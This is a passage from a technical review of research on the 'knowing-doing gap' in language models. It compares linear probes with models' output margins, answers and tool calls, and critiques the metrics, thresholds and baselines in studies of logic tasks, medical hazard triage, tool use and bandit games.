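With the threshold at 0, the model labels all five prescriptions safe, including the two dangerous ones. But the safe prescription has the higher margin in five of the six safe-dangerous pairs, so the margin's AUROC is 0.83. Moving the threshold to 3.5 correctly labels both dangerous prescriptions and raises the number of correct answers from three to four. No threshold gets all five right, because the margins of C and D are in the wrong order.

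The average margin is 3.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.58, so the average is 5.8 standard deviations above the original threshold. If the software picked words at random according to their probabilities, the model would answer NO about 8% of the time for E and 1.5% of the time for A. Someone who asked often enough could therefore detect the difference from the answers alone.

A probe rarely has this problem, because training adjusts its constant b until the dividing line falls between the two groups. The model's threshold stays at zero wherever the margins fall. Anyone who compares the probe's accuracy with the model's therefore counts a badly placed threshold as hidden knowledge.

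*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, published in September 2026, reports this failure in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. The researchers wrote 600 short logical arguments, using 30 structures on 20 topics. They tested each argument separately with a valid conclusion and an invalid one that differed by a single change in meaning, usually a reversal such as an added "not". The model had to say whether the conclusion followed. It answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%.

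The researchers trained probes on 29 of the structures and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for every structure. The probes had an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.887 for the logit margin, which needs no training. Every margin was positive, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold. The researchers then fitted a new threshold of about 2.93, again leaving out one structure at a time, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid.

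Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. Accuracy rose to 82%, and the average margin moved to almost exactly zero, but the AUROC hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples mostly shifted the margins, without making the model much better at telling valid conclusions from invalid ones. When the model reasoned in writing first, its accuracy reached 90%. A new threshold on the original margins could not have achieved that, so the reasoning probably did more than shift the margins.

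The researchers also varied the wording of the question, the answer words and the order of the options for five models. With meaningful answer words such as YES and NO, accuracy was lower the further the average margin was from the threshold (rank correlation −0.93), while the margin's AUROC varied much less. But when the models had to answer with arbitrary letters, the AUROC for the 4B version of Qwen3 fell to 0.03 in one arrangement, which means that the margin ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order and changing the threshold could not correct it.

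### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

The paper proposes comparing the probe with the margin to find out why a model's answers are no better than guessing. It distinguishes three cases:

| | Probe's AUROC | Margin's AUROC | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | A new threshold |
| Concealed | high | near 0.5 | Reading or changing hidden states |
| Absent | low | low | Neither |

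On the logic task, the 0.6B model was mainly miscalibrated. Only the difference of about 0.08 between the probe and the margin might count as concealed knowledge, and that difference shrank in larger models.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin's AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe's AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

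For the 8B model, the remaining difference was 0.008, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero. When the model could write freely, its accuracy fell to 84.8%, mostly because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO. Scoring those replies as errors would have created another apparent gap between what the model knew and what it answered.

An invalid conclusion can also sound implausible on its own, so a probe might do well without detecting whether the conclusion follows from the premises. A probe on hidden states for the conclusion alone had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the input also included the premises. For invalid conclusions that swapped who did what to whom, the figures were 0.592 and 0.915. The model had therefore checked the conclusions against the premises to some extent, but much of the overall signal came from plausibility.

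The researchers ruled out plausibility in a second task, in which the text describes an ant's moves on a grid and then states its final position. Every wrong position was the true endpoint of some other path, so the position alone did not indicate whether it was correct, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so there was little knowledge to detect. This result helps validate the method by showing that the probes do not find hidden knowledge in every task.

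On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, so the margin beat guessing by less than half as much as the probe did. The paper's conclusion that most hidden knowledge is already in the output scores therefore fits its logic task much better than its grid task.

The paper also gives reason to doubt probing studies in which models write their own answers. When models wrote the conclusions themselves, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness better than hidden states did. For the 4B model, under the strictest marking, the features had an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe had 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot in the text. Marking answers by keywords added another problem, because a probe could then score well by detecting the keywords. The probes of Gekhman and colleagues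 are less open to this criticism, because the answers were short names and were compared with other answers to the same question.

The paper lists several limits. Both tasks are artificial and in English, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters. The researchers moved the threshold by calculation, but did not test what causes the offset by changing the model's hidden states. The 0.6B model already had the offset before Alibaba trained it to follow instructions, so that training did not create the offset, but its origin remains unexplained.

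A misplaced threshold cannot explain the results in *Inside-Out* either, because adding the same number to every answer's score leaves the ranking, and therefore K, unchanged. Differences between answers might contribute, since a long or unusual name has a low probability of being written even if the model would judge it correct. P(True) largely avoids this problem, which may be why it did best among the external methods. But the probe still did better, so some knowledge may be hidden when a model recalls obscure facts that would not be hidden when it checks a logical conclusion.

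The choice of output scores also matters. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three models and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. The scores for "yes" and "no" contained mainly information that affected the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image. But when the researchers trained probes on more of the model's top-scoring words, they could also decode the sphere's size and material, which the question had not mentioned. Information can therefore reach the output scores and still be irrelevant to the answer. The margin between the candidate answers' scores is more informative, because it determines which answer the model picks.

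### Multiple-choice questions

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained probes to predict the correct option from a model's hidden state at the end of the question. They compared each probe's accuracy with the model's, taking the option the model scored highest as its answer.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B: answers | Qwen 2.5 7B: probe | Llama 3.1 8B: answers | Llama 3.1 8B: probe |
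|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8% | 80.1% | 56.7% | 76.3% |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 83.2% | 92.5% | 59.9% | 89.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.8% | 50.3% | 32.6% | 36.6% |
| MMLU (science and engineering exams) | 65.2% | 65.4% | 54.7% | 54.9% |

Models often favour a particular letter or position. To guard against this kind of offset, Park and colleagues varied the order of the options, tried 32 prompt formats, and chose the format with the most balanced answers. Choosing the highest-scoring option also compares answers within one question, so a constant preference for YES cannot explain these gaps.

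A preference for a certain kind of answer might still explain the gap between the probes and the model's own answers. In BBQ, the correct answer is often that the text does not give enough information. Park and colleagues report that Qwen chose this option in 13% to 27% of cases, compared with 38% to 51% for the probes, although the accuracies they give alongside these figures do not match their main table. They suggest that models prefer definite answers even when they should abstain. If so, adding one fitted number to the score of the "undetermined" option might close much of the gap. Park and colleagues did not test this or compare the probe with a classifier trained on the option scores.

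The probes could also have learned what correct answers tend to look like in each benchmark. In TruthfulQA, for example, correct answers are often more cautious than the popular misconceptions listed with them. Probes trained on one benchmark mostly transferred poorly to others, which fits this explanation, although they sometimes transferred well between benchmarks that needed similar skills. A classifier trained only on the text of the questions and options would help test this explanation.

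Park and colleagues also edited hidden states to make the model choose the probe's answer, which raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to as much as 73.5%. The edit inserts the probe's answer into the part of the hidden state that predicts the model's choice, so it would raise accuracy even if the probe had learned the style of correct answers from its training examples. When Qwen answered without being given options, a similar edit raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA only from 41.7% to 44.2%. On GSM8K, Qwen reached 91.6% without options or any edit, so the multiple-choice format had hidden far more ability than the probe found.

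### Answers that contradict common sense

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports one of the largest gaps between the accuracy of probes and that of the models' own answers. Nine models were given 80 questions about cause and effect in which the text contradicts common sense, for example by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer. For every model, probes trained on ordinary causal questions recovered the answer that followed from the text at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own Yes-or-No answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time, and larger models did not do much better than smaller ones.

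Ding and Zhang read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" but report no AUROC for the margin. They do report how often each model answered Yes, which gives some indication of whether the threshold was the problem. The correct answer was Yes in 47.5% of cases. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on the Yes cases and on the No cases.

| | Answered Yes | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
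| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 42.5% | 37.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 100% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 18.8% | 47.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.5% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 100% | 50.0% |

Two of these models answered Yes every time, as Qwen3-0.6B did on the logic task, so we can't tell from their answers how well their margins ranked the cases. The smallest model gave both answers about equally often and still did worse than guessing. A new threshold would probably not help it much, and concealment is a more plausible explanation for this model if the probe did read the causal direction.

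That is uncertain, because Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the labels in this test partly coincided with the format of the question. They rely more on a second test with 144 carefully matched questions, in which the probe for Qwen 2.5 14B and the model's own answers were both right every time. This test supports the claim that the causal direction is decodable, but it shows no gap between the probe and the answers.

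Ding and Zhang also copied the last layer's hidden state from a commonsense question into questions that Qwen 2.5 7B had got wrong. This corrected 57% of the answers, compared with 31% when the copied state came from a random question. But no later layer processes the copied state, so the edit gives the model the other question's answer. The experiment therefore does not show that the model had the right answer to the original question.

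Other results suggest that the form of the question matters a great deal. Qwen 2.5 7B scored almost perfectly when it had to choose between A, that the first thing causes the second, and B, the reverse. Ding and Zhang take this as evidence that the Yes-or-No format is at fault. However, A appears to have been correct in every case, so a preference for A would have produced the same score.

Finally, Ding and Zhang tried Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset to the margin, much as in the logic study. They report that a threshold of about −6.15 perfectly separated the cases used for fitting, and that the adjusted model answered Yes more often. They dismiss this as a "threshold-shift artifact". But if the margin separated those cases perfectly, its AUROC on them was 1, and the only problem was a misplaced threshold. The correct answer to every test question seems to have been Yes, so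 the increase in Yes answers cannot show whether the adjustment would work on a new mix of Yes and No cases. Ding and Zhang have released the probabilities for each question, so other researchers can calculate the margin's AUROC and compare it with the probe's.

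## How large is the gap when knowing and doing are scored alike?

Two applied studies report large gaps between what language models know and what they do, and both publish enough numbers for readers to score knowing and doing the same way. The medical study by Basu and colleagues reports a gap of 53 percentage points. The other study looks at whether models call a calculator or search engine when they need one.

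### Hazards in patient messages

Basu and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on 400 cases, of which 200 were written by a doctor and 200 were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. Doctors labelled 144 of the cases as hazards, ranging from overdoses to privacy problems. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that a care coordinator had shared the message and asked whether it contained a hazard that required action. The model answered in its own words, and a simple program, called a parser, counted the answer as detecting a hazard if it contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

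The parser found a phrase of this kind in the answers to 65 of the 144 hazards and 40 of the 256 harmless cases, so the model's sensitivity was 65/144, or 45.1%. The reported gap subtracts this sensitivity from the probe's AUROC of 98.2%, which is a different kind of score. A model that called every message a hazard would have a sensitivity of 100%. With the same probe AUROC, this method would rate the model's actions about 2 points above its knowledge, even though its answers would not distinguish hazards from harmless messages.

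The published counts allow fairer comparisons. The probe was right in 385 of the 400 cases, and the model's answers were right in 65 + 216 = 281. If we treat yes and no as two scores and count ties as half, the answers' AUROC is the average of their sensitivity and specificity, (45.1% + 84.4%)/2 = 64.8%. Even if all 15 of the probe's errors were missed hazards, it caught 129 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of about 90%, compared with 45.1% for the answers.

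All rows after the first are own calculations from the paper's figures.

| What the comparison uses | Probe | Model's answers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for the probe, sensitivity for the answers (as reported) | 98.2% | 45.1% | 53 |
| AUROC for both | 98.2% | 64.8% | 33 |
| Accuracy for both | 96.3% | 70.3% | 26 |
| Sensitivity for both | 90–100% | 45.1% | 44–55 |
| Sensitivity for both, with a better parser | 90–100% | 72.9% | 17–27 |

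The last row comes from a check in the paper's appendix. The original parser looked for advice addressed to a patient, but the model had been told it was helping a care coordinator. The model often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the parser missed. A refined parser raised sensitivity to 72.9% on the same answers, so at least 40 of the 79 reported misses were answers the original parser had misclassified. For the other model in the study, the refined parser added 7 false alarms along with 11 hits, so the higher sensitivity may come with more false alarms.

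Even a better list of medical phrases can miss a good answer. Of the 132 hazards in the doctor's cases, 21 concerned privacy. A good reply to one of these might tell the coordinator to check who is asking for the records, without mentioning a doctor or an emergency.

The probe still did better than the model's answers in every comparison. As in several earlier studies, though, the probe had learned from hundreds of labelled cases and the model had seen none.

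### What the probe could read from the text

Hazards made up 132 of the 200 cases the doctor wrote, but only 12 of the 200 real messages. A probe could therefore score well by detecting who wrote the text rather than anything medical.

There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a harmless case. In 132 × 188 = 24,816 of them, the hazard is one of the doctor's cases and the harmless one is a real message, so a probe that detects only the source gets them right. In another 132 × 68 + 12 × 188 = 11,232 pairs, both cases have the same source, and these ties count half. The AUROC is then

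(24,816 + 5,616) / 36,864 ≈ 0.83

Calling every doctor's case a hazard and every real message harmless would be right 320 times out of 400, or 80%. This is ten points better than the model's own answers. The paper reports neither figure, but both follow from its counts.

A case's source cannot explain the whole result. If the probe's AUROC covers all 400 cases together, it ordered about 680 pairs wrongly. Even if all of those were pairs of the doctor's cases, the probe would have ordered 92% of such pairs correctly. There is much more room for error on real messages. Only 2,256 pairs consist of two real messages, so the probe could have ordered 30% of these wrongly. It made 15 labelling errors in total, so it could even have labelled all 12 real hazards harmless. Basu and colleagues reasonably suggest using a probe as an independent safety monitor, but a hospital would need to see its results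 on real messages first.

The probe did almost as well at layer 0 as at layer 23, its best layer, which raises another doubt. Its AUROC was 0.964 at layer 0 and 0.982 at layer 23, and it was right in 382 and 385 cases respectively. The lowest AUROC at any layer was 0.954, at layer 3. The probe's input for each case was the average of the hidden states of all the input tokens, and at layer 0 this average is little more than a record of which words the message contains. The computation between layers 0 and 23, which is most of the model's computation, therefore added only three correct cases.

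Neither the paper nor its appendix compares the probe with a classifier trained on the text alone or with a probe on an untrained network. The result at layer 0 suggests that a simple classifier based on words would do nearly as well as the probe.

### Four attempts to correct the answers

Basu and colleagues also tried to make the models act on the information. Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs, passes its computations through 33,732 named concepts that people can inspect and change. The researchers changed the 20 most closely associated with each type of hazard. In Qwen, they set 20 features of a sparse autoencoder to the levels typical of detected hazards. They also steered Qwen separately at layers 22 and 23, along the difference between the average hidden states for detected and missed hazards. The paper calls the layer 22 edit activation patching, but the edit adds a direction instead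 of copying a hidden state.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: hazard features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: random features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
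| Qwen: steering at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The Steerling results provide little evidence about unused knowledge, because the researchers did not train a probe on that model. Its answers hardly distinguished hazards from harmless cases, with a sensitivity of 35% and a specificity of 70%. If the model used its hazard concepts to recognise danger, switching them off should have made it miss more hazards, not fewer. The changes look like general disruption, since altering random concepts caused about as much.

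Editing the sparse autoencoder's features changed no outcome. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. That is possible, but editing random features had no effect either, and a bug that kept the edits from reaching the model would produce the same result. The paper describes no test that rules out such a bug.

Steering at layer 23 worked best, with a net gain of 15 detections at the highest strength. At strength 5, the chosen direction gained a net 10 detections while a random one lost a net 6, so the choice of direction probably mattered. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10.

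It is less clear what the steering changed. The paper does not report how many of the 256 harmless cases the steered model flagged. If the model raised more alarms on hazardous and harmless cases alike, steering only lowered its threshold for flagging. Steering may also have changed the model's wording, which could turn a miss into a hit if the model wrote "call your doctor" instead of "contact the patient's healthcare provider". Basu and colleagues argue that the parser's errors affect the original and steered answers equally and so do not bias the comparison. But about half of the 79 recorded misses were parser errors, and correcting the parser recovered twice as many hazards as the best steering.

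They also conclude that the model "knows that it knows", because the steering direction separated detected from missed hazards with an AUROC of 0.814. They calculated this direction from the same 144 hazards and describe no separate test cases, so some of the separation is probably due to chance. The direction could also separate the cases by subject, because an allergic reaction is more likely than a privacy problem to prompt the phrase "call 911".

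The paper's title says these methods cannot correct the model's errors despite near-perfect internal representations. The four edits tested in the experiments did correct few answers. But for the reasons given earlier, failed steering is weak evidence about what a model uses.

### When is sending a patient home a failure to act?

Besides using a probe, researchers can measure what a model knows about an emergency by asking it. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care, and separately for a recommendation. They were following up a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. In that test, ChatGPT Health sent only 48% of emergencies to the emergency department, along with about 10% of other patients.

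Someone who decides by expected cost should refer a patient when the probability p of an emergency satisfies

p × (cost of a missed emergency) > (1 − p) × (cost of a needless referral)

If a missed emergency is r times as bad as a needless emergency referral, referral is the better choice when the probability of an emergency, p, is above 1/(1 + r). The threshold is 50% for r = 1, 17% for r = 5 and 9% for r = 10. A model that assigns a 30% probability to an emergency and tells the patient to see a doctor tomorrow has acted consistently with what it knows if r = 2, but not if r = 5. Without a value for r, we can't say from the probability that the model failed to act on what it knew.

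The four models in the main comparison stated probabilities that ranked emergencies above other cases with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99. One of them, GPT-5-mini, reportedly ran ChatGPT Health. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies. They attribute most of ChatGPT Health's failures to an unstated preference against referrals.

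The threshold was only part of the problem. Moving a threshold normally brings more false alarms, but here needless referrals did not increase. The service also caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same rate of false alarms. Yamin and colleagues could not find out why, because the version of the service that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available.

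The 64 emergencies in the main test were also only four cases with 16 variations each, as Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the basic versions of these cases to six newer models. The models recommended too little care in 17% of answers under the original instructions, which required a choice from four letters. They did so in 50% of answers when they replied freely to a patient's message, and in 21% when they had to answer the same message with a letter.

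In every free-text answer that counted as a failure, the model had recommended same-day care. The scale had no same-day option, so the judges chose "within 24–48 hours" over "emergency department now". Many free-text answers also told patients to go to hospital if they had a certain symptom or reading, and the four-level scale had no way to record conditional advice. In another experiment by the same team, free text had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for an asthma attack in all 25 free-text answers, but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a letter.

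Measured knowledge can change just as much, from near-perfect to none, depending on which token is probed. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) probed Qwen3-8B for whether a case was an emergency. The probe's AUROC was almost 1 on hidden states from the case description, but about 0.5, or chance, at the token just before the model chose an answer letter.

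The probe's low score probably does not mean the model lacked the information when it answered, because it still chose an acceptable level of care in 75% of cases. The probe read features from a sparse autoencoder that reproduced the hidden states with an error of about 34%, so the information may have been lost in that reconstruction. With only 60 cases, the probe also had little training data.

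### Calculators and search engines

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four models answer 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 TruthfulQA questions ten times each without tools. If a model got a question wrong even once, the researchers labelled a tool necessary for that model and question. They then offered the model a calculator or a search engine and recorded whether it made a call. They counted a mismatch when a model called a tool it didn't need or failed to call one it did.

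On arithmetic, the model with the fewest mismatches had them in 26.5% of cases and the model with the most in 54.0%. On TruthfulQA, the lowest share was 30.8% and the highest 41.8%. The table shows the arithmetic results. The last three columns are this report's calculations from the paper's counts.

| | Needless calls | Missing calls | Total mismatch | Called when necessary | Called when unnecessary | Mismatch if it never called |
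|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 41.7% | 76% | 45% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 26.5% | 30% | 15% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 38.5% | 26% | 14% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 54.0% | 25% | 31% | 52.1% |

Nearly all of Qwen3-8B's mismatch consists of calculator calls it didn't need. People who multiply 867 by 671 on a calculator, although they could do it on paper, have not failed to act on what they know. Such calls are errors only if there is a reason to avoid the calculator, such as a fee or a delay. Qwen3-8B also called the calculator much more often when it was necessary, so its decisions did respond to need. It seems to have had a low threshold for using a calculator, which is sensible if calls add little expense or delay.

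The two Llama models more often failed to call a calculator they needed. Llama 3.2 3B called it slightly less often when it was necessary than when it was not. This is a better candidate for a real failure, although the counts don't show whether the model knew it needed help.

The label depends partly on luck. A model that gets a problem right 95% of the time has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% chance of at least one mistake in ten attempts. The chance is 23% with five attempts and 54% with fifteen. The same problem could therefore receive either label, and the calculator would make little difference to the answer. In the appendix, the share of necessary calls for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic rises from 10.2% with five attempts to 16.3% with fifteen. Cheng and colleagues say that their conclusions do not depend on the number of attempts, but the appendix reports only how the labels change and does not repeat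 the analysis of knowing and doing with the other labels.

### When a probe stands in for a belief

To find out why the mismatches occurred, Cheng and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict from a hidden state whether a tool was necessary. They treated the probe's output at the last token and last layer as the model's belief. If the probe was right and the model acted wrongly, they attributed the error to the step from knowing to acting. If the probe was wrong and the model acted in line with it, they attributed the error to the model's knowledge. They attributed most of the errors to the step from knowing to acting in all four combinations of model and dataset they present.

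An accurate probe almost guarantees this result. The share of mismatches that the method attributes to acting is the share for which the probe is right. A program that predicted need from the length of the numbers would produce the same result if it were as accurate on those questions, but nobody would call its output the model's belief.

Another experiment in the paper shows how accurate the probes were. The researchers forced a tool call whenever the probe predicted need and blocked it otherwise, so the mismatch that remained is the probe's error rate on new questions. For Qwen3-8B, it was 9.4% on arithmetic and 19.9% on TruthfulQA. If the probe is equally accurate on matched and mismatched questions, the method will attribute about 91% of the arithmetic mismatches and 80% of the TruthfulQA mismatches to acting, regardless of what happened inside the model.

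Suppose a model always acts on its beliefs but is too cautious. It needs a calculator for 15 of 100 problems, but believes it needs one for those 15 and 40 others, so it makes 55 calls. We add a probe that predicts with 90% accuracy whether the model actually needs the calculator.

| | Probe right | Probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 40 needless calls | 36: "knew but did not act" | 4: "did not know" |
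| 60 correct decisions | 54: no error | 6: two errors that cancel out |

The method counts 42 cases as failures to act on a belief, although the model acted on its belief every time. In 36 of them, the probe correctly predicted whether the model needed a tool, but the model believed otherwise. In the other 6, the probe was wrong, and the method counted the model's correct decision as a failure. A more accurate probe would not solve the problem, because the probe learns to predict whether the model needs a tool, not whether the model believes it needs one.

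The analysis also appears to include the probe's training questions, which for TruthfulQA would number about 572. A linear probe could fit that few almost perfectly, and nearly every mismatch among them would then count as a failure to act.

Cheng and colleagues also argue from the directions of two probes, one that predicts whether a tool is necessary and one that predicts whether the model will call it. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in the last layers. They take this as evidence that the model's knowledge and actions had diverged. But perpendicular probes can still give identical predictions. For example, if a hidden state consists of two numbers that are always equal, a probe that reads only the first is perpendicular to a probe that reads only the second, but both always give the same output.

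The researchers steered the models along the direction for calling a tool, which corrected 66% to 100% of the wrong decisions. They did not steer along the direction for whether a tool is needed, arguing that no output reveals the model's belief about this. But if the model uses that information when deciding, changing it should observably change how often the model calls a tool.

The gap looks very different when it is measured from the models' own statements. In a test described in the appendix, each model first said whether a tool was necessary, yes or no, and then answered the question. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B acted against its own statement in only 2.1% of cases, and the other models did so in 3.9% to 19.6%. But their statements predicted actual need poorly, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.23, where 1 would be perfect. By this measure, the models fail mostly because they don't know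 when they need a tool.

The researchers object that asking changes the behaviour they want to study. The question altered Qwen3-8B's decision to use the calculator in 49% of arithmetic cases, and a model that has just written "no" will tend to act consistently with that answer. This is a good reason not to treat the statements as a record of what the model believed in the original task, but it does not make the probe a better record.

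The forced calls and blocks reduced Qwen3-8B's mismatch on arithmetic from 41.6% to 9.4%. Taking away its calculator would have reduced it to about 14.5%, so most of the improvement did not require a probe. The probe made much more of a difference for Llama 3.1 8B, whose mismatch fell from 37.8% to 14.8%, since taking away the calculator would have raised it to about 41%. But Cheng and colleagues do not compare the probe with a classifier given only the problem, though they acknowledge that difficulty in arithmetic is often visible in the expression.

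*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler label, counting a tool as necessary if the model fails the task without one. Probes on six models predicted this with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, which the researchers take to mean that the models already know. The tasks had three levels of difficulty, and some of the hard ones asked about invented people and events, which a text classifier might learn to recognise. Difficulty alone does not explain the result, since the AUROC was at least 0.83 within every level, and the probe also worked on some kinds of task it had not been trained on.

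They judge actions more usefully, by the accuracy of the final answers and the number of calls. Under this scoring, a needless call only adds one to the number of calls, instead of counting as much as a wrong answer. When a probe guided the decision, the models made 38% fewer calls and their accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

Sun and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% when they told it to reason, before acting, about whether it needed a tool. The model often wrote that it would call a tool but did not produce a valid call, a failure that is easy to mistake for a bad decision.

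### Choices that change the size of a gap

Researchers can make a gap larger or smaller without changing the model, through at least six choices:

- **Label:** For Llama 3.1 8B, a calculator was necessary for 34% of arithmetic problems when the label relied on five attempts, and for 44% when it relied on fifteen.
- **Metric:** The triage gap is 53 points when AUROC is set against sensitivity, and 26 when both sides are scored by accuracy.
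- **Threshold:** A 30% chance of an emergency calls for a referral only if a missed emergency is more than 2.3 times as costly as a needless one.
- **Parser:** A better search for phrases raised the triage model's sensitivity by 28 points.
- **Baseline:** Knowing only whether a doctor wrote the case gives an accuracy of 80%, so the probe's lead over that baseline is 16 points.
- **What counts as acting:** Researchers have to decide how to score advice to seek care the same day, a harmless but needless calculation, and a tool call with a formatting error.

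## Does written reasoning show what a model knew?

Probes can seem unnecessary when a model writes out its reasoning. If the hospital's model writes that warfarin and aspirin together can cause severe bleeding and then approves the prescription, the written warning is evidence, readable by anyone, that it had the information. Schmied and colleagues relied on such evidence in a game where researchers can calculate the recommended move exactly.

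### A rule for pressing buttons

The game is a multi-armed bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. The prompt describes a room with coloured buttons. Each button gives random rewards around a fixed average that the player doesn't know, and the player has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible. The button that has given the best rewards so far is a safe choice, but another may be better, and the player can only find out by pressing it.

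A standard solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. It gives every button a value and presses the one with the highest:

UCB = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times the player has pressed this button. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. A button that has never been pressed has an infinite value, so the player tries every button once first. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) explains that the reward lost by not always pressing the best button then grows only with the logarithm of the number of presses, and that no method can make it grow more slowly than that.

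Suppose a player has pressed three buttons' worth of choices ten times in all:

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | UCB value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.61 |
| Green | 3 | 0.50 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Blue | 0 | none yet | infinite | infinite |

The rule chooses blue. Without a blue button, it would choose green, although red has paid more on average.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B to write down the UCB rule, calculate every button's value, approximating if necessary, and act on the result. The model played 64 games of 50 presses each, or 3,200 decisions. The researchers counted its reasoning as correct if the button it calculated to have the highest value also had the highest value in an exact calculation. By this standard, 87% of the reasoning was correct, but in those cases the model pressed the right button only 21% of the time. In 58% of them, it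 made what the researchers call the greedy choice, the button with the highest value among those already tried (green in the example). They conclude that the model knows how to solve the task but fails to act on its knowledge.

The paper gives slightly different numbers elsewhere, with 89% for correct reasoning in the appendix and 64% for greedy choices in the introduction. Judging by one caption, the 58% and 21% may be shares of all decisions, which would make them 67% and 24% of the decisions with correct reasoning. The gap between the two shares is large on any of these readings.

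### What the 87% measures

The scoring makes "knowing" less demanding than it sounds. Once the player has tried every button, the best button it has tried is the best button overall, and pressing it counts as right. All the greedy errors therefore happened while at least one button was untried. At that stage, the model's calculation could count as correct if it gave an untried button an infinite value, even if it estimated the others badly.

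The number of errors also depends on how long a single omission lasts. A model might try nine of ten buttons and then keep pressing the best of the nine. If it calculates the tenth button's value correctly every time, it will make nine right choices and 41 greedy ones. Then 82% of its decisions will count as failures to act on knowledge, although pressing the tenth button once would have prevented most of them.

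A sample response in the paper gives an example of such a failure. Gemma had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It wrote that the other buttons had infinite values because it had not tried them, but also that green had the highest value, and it pressed green. It added that the untried buttons were highly prioritised but that green's value was high enough to justify another try.

In this case, the model followed the recommendation it had just written. The contradiction is between two statements in the text, and Schmied and colleagues treat the correct one as the model's knowledge. It would be just as reasonable to treat "green is highest" as what the model believed when it chose. The paper gives no count of how often the reasoning named the wrong button, so we can't tell from one sample how much of the gap arose this way.

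The sample also contains arithmetic errors. Gemma gave blue a value of 1.17 and green 1.47, but the formula and the averages it had written down yield about 1.6 and about 1.75. It still ranked green above blue, and the researchers accept approximate values because they don't expect the model to handle logarithms and square roots exactly. But a model that writes the formula correctly and then miscalculates may be reproducing a familiar procedure without being able to carry it out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the knowing-doing gap this way, as a failure to execute an algorithm that the model itself wrote, and points out that an ordinary program can run the algorithm instead.

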